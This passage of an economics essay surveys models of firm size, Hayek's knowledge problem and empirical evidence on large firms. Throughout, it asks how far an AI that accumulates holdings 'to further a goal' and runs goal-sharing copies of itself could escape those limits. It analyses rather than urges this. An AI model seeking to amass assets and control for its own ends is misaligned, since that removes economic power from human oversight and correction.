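With 10,000 reports to total, the first hundred processors remove almost 99% of the delay. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 processors saves only five more steps, and no number of processors can bring the delay below 15. This is because the number of reports included in a total can at most double in each step, so after a first step in which each processor reads a report, it takes 14 more to cover all 10,000. The minimum delay with parallel copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of reports, reaching 25 steps for ten million reports and 35 for ten billion.

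The right-hand column is closer to what Kaldor had in mind. If one person has to read every total, adding subordinates beyond the first hundred makes the firm slower. Radner's method avoids this because the head never reads most of the totals. She processes the same number of raw reports as everyone else and then receives only about log₂P totals, or 12 if there are 4,096 processors. Her direct subordinates have different ranks, an arrangement that AT&T called "skip-level reporting". *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995) reports that Radner did not think this arrangement was common in companies.

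The fast method can also reduce mistakes. Schulte and Grüner suppose that managers look for the best project by comparing two at a time, and that they sometimes discard the better one. If there are 1,024 projects and 5% of comparisons go wrong, their formula implies that one manager working through the list would end up with the best project about 2% of the time, because a project early in the list has to be chosen in hundreds of comparisons. With 512 managers in Radner's hierarchy, each project goes through at most ten comparisons, and the best one is selected 60% of the time. Extra levels help here because they replace a much longer sequence of comparisons, whereas in Williamson's firm each level lost more of the head's intentions.

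### The length of a step

Radner's formula gives the number of steps but not how long each one takes. If a person needs an hour to absorb a report and update a summary, one manager would need 10,000 hours for all the reports, or about five working years, and the fastest hierarchy would need 15 steps, or 15 hours. Adding managers could not reduce the number of steps further, but faster processing would shorten each one. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2024 estimate that AI models process information 10 to 100 times faster than people. At 100 times human speed, one AI would finish in 100 hours and a hierarchy of copies in nine minutes.

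Faster processing takes more resources, however, and copies running on the same hardware have to share them. In Cukrowski's version of the model, the length of a step depends on how much capital and labour each processor has. Splitting a fixed budget between two processors helps only if each runs at more than half the original speed. At exactly half speed, the two together process the reports no faster than one did, and then they need an extra step to combine their totals. If each runs at 70% of the original speed, splitting cuts the delay by almost 30%. The owner of a data centre would face the same choice between making one copy faster and running more copies.

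Experience can also reduce the time needed to process information. In Bolton and Dewatripont's (1994) model, communication takes time because people must absorb what others send them, and they can absorb it faster by specialising in one type of information. An AI copy that already had a factory's records in its context would probably need less time to understand the next report from that factory.

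### When the world changes in the meantime

Delay matters only because the reports go out of date. Van Zandt and Radner study a firm that has to forecast the total demand of its n sales offices in every period. Although everyone in the firm shares the same aims and the firm can employ as many processors as it likes, each forecast can include only a limited number of recent figures, because combining them takes time. Van Zandt and Radner call this the "iron law of delay".

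The problem comes from combining many decisions into one. If each of n firms has to choose the better of two projects, n managers can do it in a single step. If the firms merge and want the best n of all 2n projects, the merged firm needs more than log₂n steps, however many managers it has.

An invented example shows how this can limit size. Suppose the offices' demands are independent, and 95% of any departure from an office's normal demand persists into the next period. Each processing step takes one period. A firm with one office uses figures that are one period old, and its forecast removes 90% of the unpredictability in demand, measured by variance. A firm that combines reports from 1,024 offices must use figures 11 periods old, and its forecast removes only 32%. With about a million offices, the figures are 21 periods old and the forecast removes 12%. A large firm could do somewhat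 better by combining fresh figures from some offices with older ones from others, but it cannot have fresh figures from all offices.

If each step took only a tenth of a period, the firm with a million offices would remove 81% of the variance. It would still be at a disadvantage to an equally fast small firm, but the disadvantage would be much smaller.

Delay does not always make large firms less efficient. Van Zandt and Radner find that the result depends on how the offices' demands are related and on what errors cost:

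- If demands are independent and the cost of an error rises with its square, delay limits the size of the firm. Without delay, size would make no difference to cost per office.
- If every office follows the same trend apart from random noise, and a firm twice as large can tolerate errors twice as large, bigger is always at least as good. The large firm can forecast the trend from a few offices, just as a small firm would, and apply it to all of them.
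- If demand has both a shared part and a lasting local part, the most efficient firm can be one with a single office, even with the same tolerance for errors.

An AI that owned 10,000 similar solar farms might therefore need only one electricity price forecast, but it would have to track much more information if it owned 10,000 restaurants with different customers.

A firm can sometimes do better by leaving information unread. In *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001) model a firm that estimates one changing quantity from noisy observations. A larger sample averages out more of the noise but takes longer to process. If the variance of the noise is 100 times that of one period's change, and combining n observations takes log₂n periods, their simplest formula gives a best sample size of 64 observations, even if managers cost nothing. If each step,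 including the wait for the next sample, took a hundredth of the time, the best sample size would be about 8,000.

Firms can also reduce delay by leaving some decisions to divisions. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) models a head office that distributes a resource among shops whose needs keep changing. With 1,024 shops, calculating the allocation centrally takes 14 periods. If the head office instead divides the resource among 32 divisions, and each division distributes its share among 32 shops, the divisions can use data only nine periods old. This takes only about 4% more computation, though the head office's own decisions then rest on data 18 periods old.

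With any fixed number of layers, the cost per shop eventually rises as the firm grows. If the firm can add layers and managers are free, Van Zandt finds no limit to its size, although the decisions made at the top become less and less valuable. If managers have to be paid, the firm has a best size, which is smaller when conditions change faster. Copies of an AI need computing power, so they would be like paid managers, though perhaps very cheap ones. An owner who reached the best size could still buy more shops and run them as a separate organisation, but would have to give up transfers between the two.

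How much an AI gains from speed also depends on whether its rivals have it too. Van Zandt and Radner mention a study that linked information technology to smaller firms, which is surprising if slow management limits firm size. They suggest that better technology also lets competitors react faster, so every firm's surroundings change more quickly. If an AI's rivals used equally fast copies, prices and orders might change about as much during each step as they did before. The AI would keep more of its advantage in managing forests or dams, since trees and rivers would not speed up.

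### Assets that affect one another

A firm forecasting total demand needs only one number from each part of the business, but someone choosing investments usually needs more, because the risk of holding one asset depends on what else the owner holds. *The decentralization of information processing in the presence of interactions* (Vayanos, 2003) models an organisation whose hierarchy assembles a portfolio of risky assets. Agents lose useful information when they combine their reports, and the best decision for one agent depends on what the others decide. Of these models, this is the closest to an AI managing large and varied holdings.

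Suppose that each of ten divisions makes an investment that typically gains or loses $10 million. If the investments are unrelated, many of the gains and losses cancel out, and the whole organisation typically gains or loses about $32 million. If all ten depend in the same way on the price of oil, it typically gains or loses $100 million. Each division could report the same expected return and the same risk in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the head would have to know how the investments are related to each other, and an organisation with 10,000 assets has almost 50 million pairs of them.

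Vayanos finds that in the best hierarchy each agent typically has just one subordinate, so the organisation is a chain. Ability is worth at least as much at the bottom of the chain as at the top. Both results can reverse if agents benefit from specialising.

A chain combines reports slowly. If 1,000 of Radner's processors formed a chain, they would take 1,009 steps to combine 10,000 reports, compared with 20 in the fastest hierarchy. A chain also has many more hand-overs where a message can be distorted. Faster copies would shorten the wait, but they could not recover details that an earlier summary left out.

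According to *The Efficiency of Decentralized Investment Management Systems*, an institution can safely leave investment decisions to its departments and pass less information upwards when a simple total adequately summarizes certain assets. Even then, department managers should generally act as if they minded risk less than the institution does, since each is responsible for only part of its wealth. An AI copy that managed a department as cautiously as the owner would manage the entire portfolio would take too little risk, even if its goals exactly matched the owner's.

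## Can the knowledge needed to run many assets be gathered in one place?

The models in the last two sections mostly assume that managers can put what they know into a message, even if it may arrive late or garbled. The economist Friedrich Hayek disagreed, arguing that no central authority, however able its staff, could collect all the knowledge needed to run an economy. If the same is true of a large collection of factories, farms and shops, then copying managers and speeding them up would solve only part of the problem.

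### The calculation debate

Hayek was joining a dispute about socialism that the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had started in 1920. Suppose a railway can go through a mountain, which takes more steel and labour, or around it, which takes more land and fuel. A private company adds up the prices and picks the cheaper route. But if the state owns all the steel and land, nobody trades them, so they have no prices and planners can't work out which route costs less. Mises thought planning would fail for this reason even if everyone worked selflessly.

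Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. Lange's board would start with any list of prices, then raise the prices of goods that ran short and lower those of goods that piled up, until supply matched demand. Even some of Mises's defenders now think he put too much weight on prices as a unit of account. In *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, Megger (2025) concedes that a planner could work out, without any common unit, which goods a given stock of resources can produce, though the computation would be much harder.

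In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) shifted the argument from prices to knowledge. He wrote that the facts about resources, techniques and people's wants are scattered among many people, and that if one mind had them all, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and a shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half-empty. A central office that relies on statistics loses such facts, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality.

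Hayek thought that prices solve much of this problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and tens of thousands of people use it more sparingly. They do not need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin, and perhaps only a handful do.

This argument combines several claims, and more computing power would not affect them all equally:

- Knowledge is dispersed among many people.
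- Much of it is *tacit*: its holders use it but cannot readily put it into words or data. Hayek's essay does not use the word, but he did hold that such knowledge cannot enter into statistics.
- It changes quickly. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change.
- No single mind could process it all.
- Some of it exists only because people act on prices and ownership. Hayek's followers have developed this claim further than the 1945 essay did.

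An AI with large holdings would in one respect have an easier task than Hayek's planner, who has to serve millions of people whose wants only they know. An AI pursuing its own goal already knows what it wants and needs to find out only what each of its assets could contribute. If it sells things to people, it also has to know what they will pay, but it can learn much of that from market prices.

### Lange's computer

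Computing power bears most directly on the claim that no single mind could process so much knowledge. Hayek and others had objected that nobody could solve the thousands of equations that describe a planned economy. Lange returned to this objection in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) and answered that an electronic computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He regarded the market as an old computing device that works slowly and may overshoot or never settle.

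He granted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, or that a large enough computer might cost too much. He also wanted to check computed forecasts against the actual market for consumer goods, which socialist countries already had.

Computers have improved enormously since then. Nieto and Navarro (2019) argue that computing a plan for millions of products is now feasible. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If an economy has ten million products and each directly uses a hundred others, the table of inputs has a billion entries. A modern computer can go through them in seconds, and could repeat this many times to improve a plan step by step.

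Lange's reply does little to answer the other claims. His computer needs figures for what each factory could produce in circumstances that have not arisen yet, and Hayek's complaint was that nobody has these figures in one place. Once somebody has recorded a change, faster processing helps by shortening the delays that Van Zandt and Radner studied. But noticing that a machine has stopped still takes sensors or people on the spot, and a way to report what they find. Gmeiner and Harper (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, point out that the decades-old arguments of Mises and Hayek do not account for the vast changes in technology since then.

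### How few numbers can a price system use?

Economists later made Hayek's point about tin mathematically precise. Leonid Hurwicz, who had studied with Hayek, proposed comparing economic systems by the size of the messages that people in them must exchange.

Albrecht (2023), in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, illustrates this with six people. Three buyers would pay up to $3, $2 and $1 for one unit of a good, and three sellers would accept $0, $1 and $2. Someone who knows these valuations announces a price of $1.50 and tells the buyers at $3 and $2 to buy, the sellers at $0 and $1 to sell, and the other two not to trade. Each person checks the instruction against their own valuation, and if all six accept, the outcome is efficient. The announcement needs only six numbers, one price and five trades, because purchases must equal sales and the sixth trade therefore follows from the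 other five.

The same counting works for *n* people and *L* divisible goods. The announcement needs L − 1 relative prices. It also needs L − 1 trades for everyone except the last person, since each person's budget determines their trade in the remaining good. The total is

(L − 1) + (n − 1)(L − 1) = n(L − 1)

or 99,000 numbers for 1,000 people and 100 goods. Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, proved that no system can reliably confirm efficient outcomes with smaller messages, if people respond only to their own circumstances and the messages satisfy a continuity condition. The condition excludes tricks such as packing 12 and 34 into the single number 1324, where a small error in the message can greatly change its meaning. In 1982 James Jordan showed that competitive prices are the only way to achieve this minimum without making anyone worse off than if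 they had not traded. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* extends the result to economies with production.

How much less information a price system needs than a central office depends on how complicated people's circumstances are. If everyone spends a fixed share of their income on each good, then 99 shares and a list of 100 possessions describe a person completely. A central office would need 199,000 numbers to describe 1,000 people, only about twice as many as the price system needs. But if a factory's output depends on 100 inputs, each of which can take ten levels in any combination, a complete table for that one factory has 10^100 entries, more than any technology could transmit.

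Albrecht concludes that AI cannot change the comparison between markets and planning, because markets need the least information no matter what computers exist. He is right that markets need the least, but a planner with a fast network may have no trouble sending twice that amount. The theorems also count only the numbers needed to confirm a good outcome, not the work of finding it.

The theorems also don't require private owners. *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation* (Chander, 1983) shows that a price process designed for planning in socialist economies is informationally efficient too. Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the data would give each resource a number representing its value in other uses. An AI could likewise give its copies internal prices for steel or computing time and let them make their own decisions. Albrecht asks what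 use a planner would be if the best she could do was mimic the market. An AI that owned the assets would still benefit from mimicking the market, because it would keep the proceeds.

A small set of prices may no longer convey enough information when goods are indivisible and their values depend on one another, as with radio licences for neighbouring regions. Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure certain to find the best division of such goods must also find prices that support it, in general one for every possible bundle. With 30 items there are 2^30 − 1 bundles, more than a billion. They considered this beyond any human or machine. A billion numbers now fit in a few gigabytes, but 60 items would have about a billion times as many bundles.

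This holds even if everyone reports truthfully, so copies of an AI that shared a goal would face it too. Some cases are easier. If the items are identical, for example, getting close to the best allocation takes very little communication. But if the items interact in arbitrary ways, even guaranteeing a better result than giving everything to whoever values it most can require an enormous number of messages. An AI with thousands of interdependent assets would therefore have to settle for a decent allocation, as markets do.

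### Who should own the ovens?

People cannot send headquarters knowledge that they are unable to express. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI is reducing the amount of such knowledge. Companies have digitised their archives and operating records. Models can also extract know-how from examples, such as transcripts of experienced staff dealing with customers, and find patterns in fraud or protein structure that no person could list. Once the knowledge is in a database or a model's weights, headquarters can copy it.

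To work out what follows for ownership, they use a model with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Their contracts cannot cover everything that might happen, so if the parties fall out, it matters who owns the ovens. The parties first agree who will own what. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce and divide the gains.

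The two managers and headquarters divide what they produce by the *Shapley value*, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. Because the managers cannot produce together without headquarters, a manager who joins before headquarters can use only what she owns. This happens in three of the six possible orders. In one order she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in two she joins last. Her reward for extra effort is therefore one half of what the effort would add if she worked alone, plus one sixth of what it would add with headquarters only, plus one third of what it would add with everyone.

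Two more numbers describe the business. When headquarters directs both cafés together, it multiplies what a manager's extra effort produces by λ, the *coordination multiplier*. *Local autonomy*, α, is the fraction of her effort's value that she could still obtain without headquarters if she owned her café. This α is unrelated to Williamson's compliance parameter.

If headquarters owns the cafés, a manager working alone has nothing to work with, but her effort is worth λ times as much when she works with headquarters. If she owns her café, she loses the multiplier but gains the fallback. Leaving out the one third that is the same in both cases, her incentive is λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership is therefore better if

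λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters' own incentives are also stronger if it owns the cafés, so nothing pulls the other way.

The result changes if only the local manager can hold the local knowledge and the ovens are useless without it. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café when it deals with the first manager alone, because neither of them knows how to run the second café. Headquarters has the same incentives whoever owns the ovens, but the managers have weaker incentives if headquarters does, because learning about the neighbourhood no longer improves their fallback. Local ownership therefore always produces more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

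Headquarters may also have more data than it can handle. Suppose there are *N* local managers with one asset each, and headquarters can process only *K* of the assets. Adding up the managers' incentives, and leaving out what is the same in both cases, gives

- central ownership: K × λ × (N − 1)/(2(N + 1))
- local ownership: N × [(N − 1)/(2(N + 1)) + α/2]

Central ownership is better if the first is larger, which means

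λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 assets and α = 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed about 6.0 if headquarters can process 20 assets, but only about 1.2 if it can process all 100. To meet it, coordination would have to make a manager's effort about six times as productive in the first case and about 20% more productive in the second. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can also do better with a smaller λ if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

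The figure of 6.0 also depends on a harsh assumption. In the equations, if headquarters owns an asset but cannot process it, the asset's manager gets no reward for what she and headquarters could produce together. If such assets kept their ordinary, uncoordinated value, the threshold would drop to about 2.0. A headquarters with limited attention could then own a good deal more than it could coordinate.

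For an AI, the more important assumption is that managers work harder when they have something to fall back on. A copy of the AI that shared its goals would not need that incentive. It would study the neighbourhood's tastes without being promised ownership of the ovens. The AI could own every café and put a copy in each one, with authority to act on whatever it learned there. Hayek wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", a role the copy would fill. Knowledge that cannot be transmitted would then limit how centrally the AI could run its holdings, but it would hardly limit how much the AI could own.

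The copy would still have to acquire the knowledge. To do so, it might need a body, good sensors or the customers' trust, and copying the weights provides none of these.

### Mrs. Fields and Walmart

Retail chains were moving decisions from shops to headquarters long before current AI systems existed. In the 1980s, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a central computer program that used forecasts of customer traffic to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level."

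Walmart began linking its stores to its headquarters by satellite in 1987, so managers there could see each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 it had a system that generated restocking orders for each store and shared live data with suppliers. Central managers decided what each store would sell and how much of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think such a headquarters can now learn more from sales data about local customers and spare stock than a shopkeeper would know.

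These cases show that some knowledge stays local only until somebody records it. But they are favourable cases for a central office, because both chains had many similar shops making the same kinds of sale every day, which produced plentiful data. Walmart also bought its goods from outside suppliers at prices it could compare, which Mises's planner could not do. Even with plentiful data, till records show what customers bought but give little evidence of what they would have bought if the shops had stocked other goods.

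Broader trends are also consistent with centralisation. The four largest American retailers made less than 15% of retail sales in the 1970s and make over 40% today. Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow, though more in sales than in staff. But other things also changed over those decades, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

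Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list several factors that favour local decisions. Models do worse in rare situations with little data, and people still have an advantage in dexterity and in reading faces. Signals take time to cross long distances. Contracts between machines would be incomplete, like contracts between people. Laws may require a human to decide, and people may prefer a human judge or therapist. They expect the technical obstacles to matter in a shrinking share of the economy, though local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent periods.

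### Can an AI discover what nobody knows yet?

The calculation debate has returned with the rise of AI. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu warns that even benign centralisation would have economic and political drawbacks. In *AI and the upside-down world* (September 2026), the Dutch pension investor APG discusses a *Financial Times* columnist's suggestion that AI may undermine the strongest argument against central planning.

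Economists of the Austrian school, who follow Mises and Hayek, mostly answer that gathering data is not enough. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* argues that data are only an incomplete substitute for knowledge, which involves perception and judgement. The cost of a resource depends on what people would have to give up to use it, and a machine has no stake in that unless humans tell it what to care about. This objection is reasonable against a planning computer with no aims of its own, but much weaker against an AI that accumulates holdings to further a goal, because that AI would have its own reasons to prefer one use of a resource to another.

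Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, adds that people may not report truthfully to a planner and may game its targets. An AI's copies would have no reason to do either if they shared its goals, though its human suppliers and customers still might.

Megger goes further. Drawing on the physicist Roger Penrose, he suggests that human judgement may not follow any algorithm, in which case no computer could fully work out what people will do. Penrose's view is highly controversial, and even if he were right, the argument would prove little about the limits on an AI's holdings. A shopkeeper cannot fully work out what her customers will do either, and she stays in business by guessing better than her rivals. Megger accepts that much human activity is predictable and insists only that surprises will remain, but they would remain for everybody, including the AI's competitors.

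A harder problem for planners is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Albrecht points out that nobody could have reported demand for the iPhone to a central office before someone imagined an iPhone. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that AI cannot take over this work because machines can pursue goals and adapt to circumstances, but only people can create new goals, as entrepreneurs do all the time. A state that abolished private business would lose its entrepreneurs, and faster computers would not replace them.

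An AI that bought companies in a market economy could leave the market in place. It could hire entrepreneurs, buy the firms they start, or have its copies try out new products and see what sells. How well the copies would do this is an empirical question. Huerta de Soto stated in *Socialism, Economic Calculation and Entrepreneurship*, first published in 1992, that computers would never create new information. But APG notes that AI now solves mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades. Inventing a product that people want is a different skill from finding a proof, but it is now hard to argue that machines can only apply what someone has already discovered.

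Huerta de Soto also gave an early version of the argument that computers make an economy harder to plan. He argued that if planners and citizens get equally good computers, the citizens will use theirs to create more knowledge, and more complicated knowledge, so the planners will fall further behind. He compared computers to printing, which made society richer and harder to control. In *AI and Political Economy*, Robson and Tosi apply the argument to AI, reasoning that a planning AI would have to model every other AI in the economy, including how each of them models the rest.

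Computers make planning harder only if other people have them too and new facts multiply faster than the planner's capacity to absorb them. Suppose the rest of the economy generates 1,000 relevant facts a day and an AI can absorb 200 of them. If everyone's computing power rises tenfold, and facts increase in proportion, the AI will absorb 2,000 of 10,000, which is still a fifth. If only the AI improves, it can absorb all 1,000. Huerta de Soto asserts that facts will multiply faster than the capacity to absorb them because the important knowledge is tacit and cannot reach the planner at all, but this assumes much of what he set out to prove. *Is economic calculation impossible in socialism?* criticises his argument as resting on circular reasoning or on problems that information technology has already solved.

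Robson and Tosi give a better reason to expect the difficulty to grow quickly. If ten AIs each model all the others, they need 90 models, while 1,000 AIs need 999,000, even before any of them considers what the others think of it. But hardly anyone in a market needs to model everyone else. Hayek's tin users did not have to know why tin had become scarce, and an AI buying tin could look at the price without knowing what 1,000 other AIs thought about it. The reflexive objection is therefore much weaker against an owner who still trades in a market than against a planner who has replaced it.

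## Do real firms run into a size limit?

If coordination costs rise with size, as Williamson and Kaldor predicted, large firms should grow more slowly or earn less than they otherwise would. This is hard to check because large firms also benefit from economies of scale, so comparing their profits with those of small firms shows only the net effect. The management consultant Staffan Canbäck complained that nobody had coherently quantified the disadvantages of size, and tried to do so in his doctoral thesis, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2002). He and two colleagues later published the main results in *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance* (Canbäck, Samouel and Price, 2006).

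### Canbäck's test

Canbäck collected data on 784 American manufacturers with 1998 sales over $500 million. Nobody can directly observe the four disadvantages Williamson listed, so Canbäck chose a stand-in for each. He reasoned, for example, that firms have to pay alienated employees more to keep them, and that merit pay works badly in research because it is hard to tell who contributed what.

| Disadvantage | Stand-in | Firms with data | Effect on growth | Effect on profitability |
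|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees stop caring | Labour cost per employee | 146 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Senior managers become insulated | Age of the company; average tenure of its officers | 638; 163 | −0.61* | −0.46 |
| Pay does not follow merit | Research spending as a share of sales | 489 | −0.06 | −0.37* |
| Information becomes distorted | Number of levels in the hierarchy | 386 | +0.09 | −0.16 |

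The effects are in standard deviations, so a firm whose managers were one standard deviation more insulated grew 0.61 standard deviations more slowly. Only the two effects with an asterisk were statistically significant. Economies of scale had a positive effect of 0.48 on profitability, and Canbäck concluded that the advantages and disadvantages of size roughly cancel out. He estimated, crudely by his own account, that without the disadvantages the 100 largest firms would have grown about four percentage points faster a year and been worth $5.4 trillion instead of $4.8 trillion.

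In the model, a firm's size is also very strongly linked to its disadvantages, with a coefficient of 0.92. But this link comes mostly from the number of levels, which almost inevitably rises as a firm hires more people and had no clear effect on performance. Research spending affected profitability, but across the whole sample it was unrelated to size. Size could therefore have hurt these firms mainly through insulation, since larger firms tended to be older and to have longer-serving officers.

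Age is a poor measure of insulation, however. Old firms tend to be in mature industries, which grow slowly regardless of how well their managers listen, and Canbäck did not adjust for industry. The estimated effect of insulation on profitability changed sign, from +0.26 to −0.33, when he allowed for old firms being survivors and therefore likely to be profitable. Research spending is also a poor measure of weak incentives, because it directly reduces this year's profit. For labour costs, Canbäck had 1998 figures from only 52 firms and extrapolated the rest from earlier years.

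The result on levels bears most directly on Williamson's theory of control loss, but it is weak because the number of levels varied little between firms. The average was 7.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.8. Canbäck also wondered why information should be more distorted inside a firm than when it travels a similar distance through a market. If it isn't, distortion would be a drawback of doing complicated things and would not limit the size of firms in particular.

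The results are weak evidence that copying would help an AI escape the limits on firm size. Poor incentives and self-serving managers seem to do more harm than garbled messages, but the proxies used to measure these problems are rough. Insulation is also partly an information problem, because an insulated manager doesn't know what is happening lower down.

Canbäck measured size by the number of employees, partly because he expected the disadvantages to come from "human frailties". He therefore tested the disadvantages of running a large organisation, not those of owning a lot. Even in manufacturing, a firm can employ fewer people without owning less. Between 1979 and 1994, employment at large American manufacturers fell from 16 million to 11 million, which Canbäck and colleagues take as a sign that firms face a limit. Yet these firms had kept about the same share of manufacturing output,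 measured by value added, since the mid-1960s, so they may just have needed fewer people.

### A distribution without a best size

If every firm had the same best size, firms would bunch around it. In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, Axtell (2001) looked at all 5.5 million American firms in the 1997 economic census and found no bunching. Among those with at least one employee at the time of the count, sizes closely followed *Zipf's law*, under which the share of firms with at least s employees is proportional to 1/s, so doubling s halves the number of firms that reach it. Revenue followed almost the same pattern.

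Axtell's counts also provide a check on the very top of the distribution. The right-hand column below starts from the 7,408 firms with at least 1,094 employees and applies Zipf's law to them.

| Employees, at least | Firms in 1997 | Firms expected under Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| 9,842 | 842 | 823 |
| 29,525 | 232 | 274 |
| 88,574 | 54 | 91 |
| 265,721 | 6 | 30 |
| 797,162 | 0 | 10 |

The law fits well for firms with up to about 30,000 employees. Above that size, firms are rarer than it predicts, and the shortfall grows steadily with size. Something may have limited the growth of the largest firms, though no particular size stands out as a ceiling.

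Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, dispute that firm sizes follow Zipf's law. Using confidential census records and a statistical method better suited to telling similar curves apart, they find that a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, fits better than a power law even among most groups of very large firms. In the published version, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023), a combination of the two fits better still. But *A tale of two tails*, which uses the British censuses of 1851 and 1861, finds a power law among the larger firms and firmly rejects the lognormal.

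Whichever curve is right, it is weak evidence for or against diseconomies of scale, because an economy can produce the same curve with or without them. In the worked example of Lucas's theory, a manager with twice the talent of another employs 32 times as many people. If such managers are also 32 times as rare, firm sizes follow Zipf's law exactly, even though every firm is at its own size limit.

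Now suppose that firms have no size limit and that each grows or shrinks by a random percentage every year, whatever its size. These percentages compound, so a few lucky firms become enormous, and firm sizes follow a lognormal distribution. With small changes to this model, such as a minimum firm size, random growth can also produce a power law.

The data rule out a single best size for all firms. They also suggest that any disadvantage of size is modest over a wide range. Firms with 1,000 and 100,000 employees have coexisted for decades, and competition would tend to eliminate whichever was much less efficient. Growth rates are more informative than a snapshot of sizes, and in Canbäck's sample larger firms tended to grow more slowly, though individual firms varied a great deal.

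### The largest employers

When Canbäck collected his data, no American business had more than a million employees. At the start of 2025, Walmart had about 2.1 million, and Amazon had more than 1.5 million. Among public employers, the National Health Service in England has about 1.5 million staff, and the American defence department has nearly three million people, including reservists.

The record for private firms has more than doubled in less than thirty years, so the largest firm at any given time is a poor guide to how large firms can become. Walmart's centralised ordering may have helped. Still, Walmart employs only about one in 1,700 of the world's workers, so the lack of a visible limit doesn't mean that firms can grow without difficulty. Public employers are weaker evidence because they don't have to make a profit. They show that people can run an organisation of three million, but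 not that they can run it efficiently.

### What cheaper information did to managers

If the effort of handling information limits how much managers can run, computers should have changed how firms work. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) found in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* that the effect depends on what the computers do. Databases should move decisions down the hierarchy because they help people find answers themselves, while networks should move decisions up because they make it easier to ask someone else.

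The reasoning extends Garicano's theory of workers who pass hard problems to a manager. In that theory, workers can learn more or ask more, and the firm chooses the cheaper mixture. If workers learn to deal with a fraction z of the types of problem, starting with the most common, the cost per worker is

a·z + h·(1 − F(z))·m

Here a is the cost of learning every type, F(z) is the share of actual problems the worker can solve, h is the fraction of a manager's time each question takes, and m is the cost of a manager. As before, one manager can support 1/(h(1 − F(z))) workers.

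Suppose that a = 0.1, h = 0.1, m = 1 and F(z) = 1 − (1 − z)². Workers then do best to learn half the types of problem. They ask for help with 25% of their problems, so one manager can support 40 workers. If a database halves the cost of learning, workers ask for help with only about 6% of problems, and the manager can support 160. If a network instead cuts the time to answer each question by a fifth, workers learn less and ask for help with about 39% of problems, so the manager can support only 32. With other numbers the span could widen, because the time saved on each question could outweigh the increase in questions.

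To test this, Bloom and colleagues surveyed manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They asked how much say plant managers had over investment, hiring, new products and marketing, and how much say production workers had over their tasks and pace. They then matched the answers to data on the software each firm used.

Plant managers had more freedom in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that brings a company's records together. Production workers had more freedom where they used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both technologies were associated with more people reporting directly to each manager. Data networks were associated with less freedom for both groups and had no clear effect on the number of direct reports. These are mostly correlations, but the results held up when the researchers used a firm's distance from the birthplace of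 SAP, the leading planning software, to predict whether it had adopted such software.

This study measured who makes decisions rather than firm size, so it doesn't show whether easier access to information raised the limit on size. It does suggest that fast links between AI copies would not automatically let a central copy oversee more, because the other copies might use them to refer more decisions to it. Better local information would more reliably reduce the central copy's workload.

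Firms have become flatter. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied more than 300 large American companies between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. They found that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to seven, while the number of levels between division heads and the chief executive fell by more than a quarter. Wulf and Maria Guadalupe later attributed part of the change to foreign competition, so computers were not necessarily the reason. In 2012 Wulf also reported that flatter firms often gave the people at the top more control, because removing a level brought the chief executive closer to the divisions and made it easier to interfere.

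Early evidence on AI points towards larger, flatter firms. Tania Babina and colleagues found that American firms that hired more AI specialists in the 2010s grew faster in sales and employment, mainly if they were already large. Junior staff also became a larger share of these firms' workforces, while middle and senior managers became a smaller share. But AI in those years mostly made predictions for people to act on, so these findings are weak evidence about firms managed by AI systems.

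### Funds that choose their investments

Investment funds resemble an AI with large holdings more closely than manufacturers do, because they mainly own things. An *active* fund tries to beat the market by choosing which shares to buy. Chen, Hong and colleagues found in *Does Fund Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance* (2004) that active funds earn lower returns as they grow, both before and after fees. The effect was strongest in funds that bought shares in small companies, whose shares trade less often.

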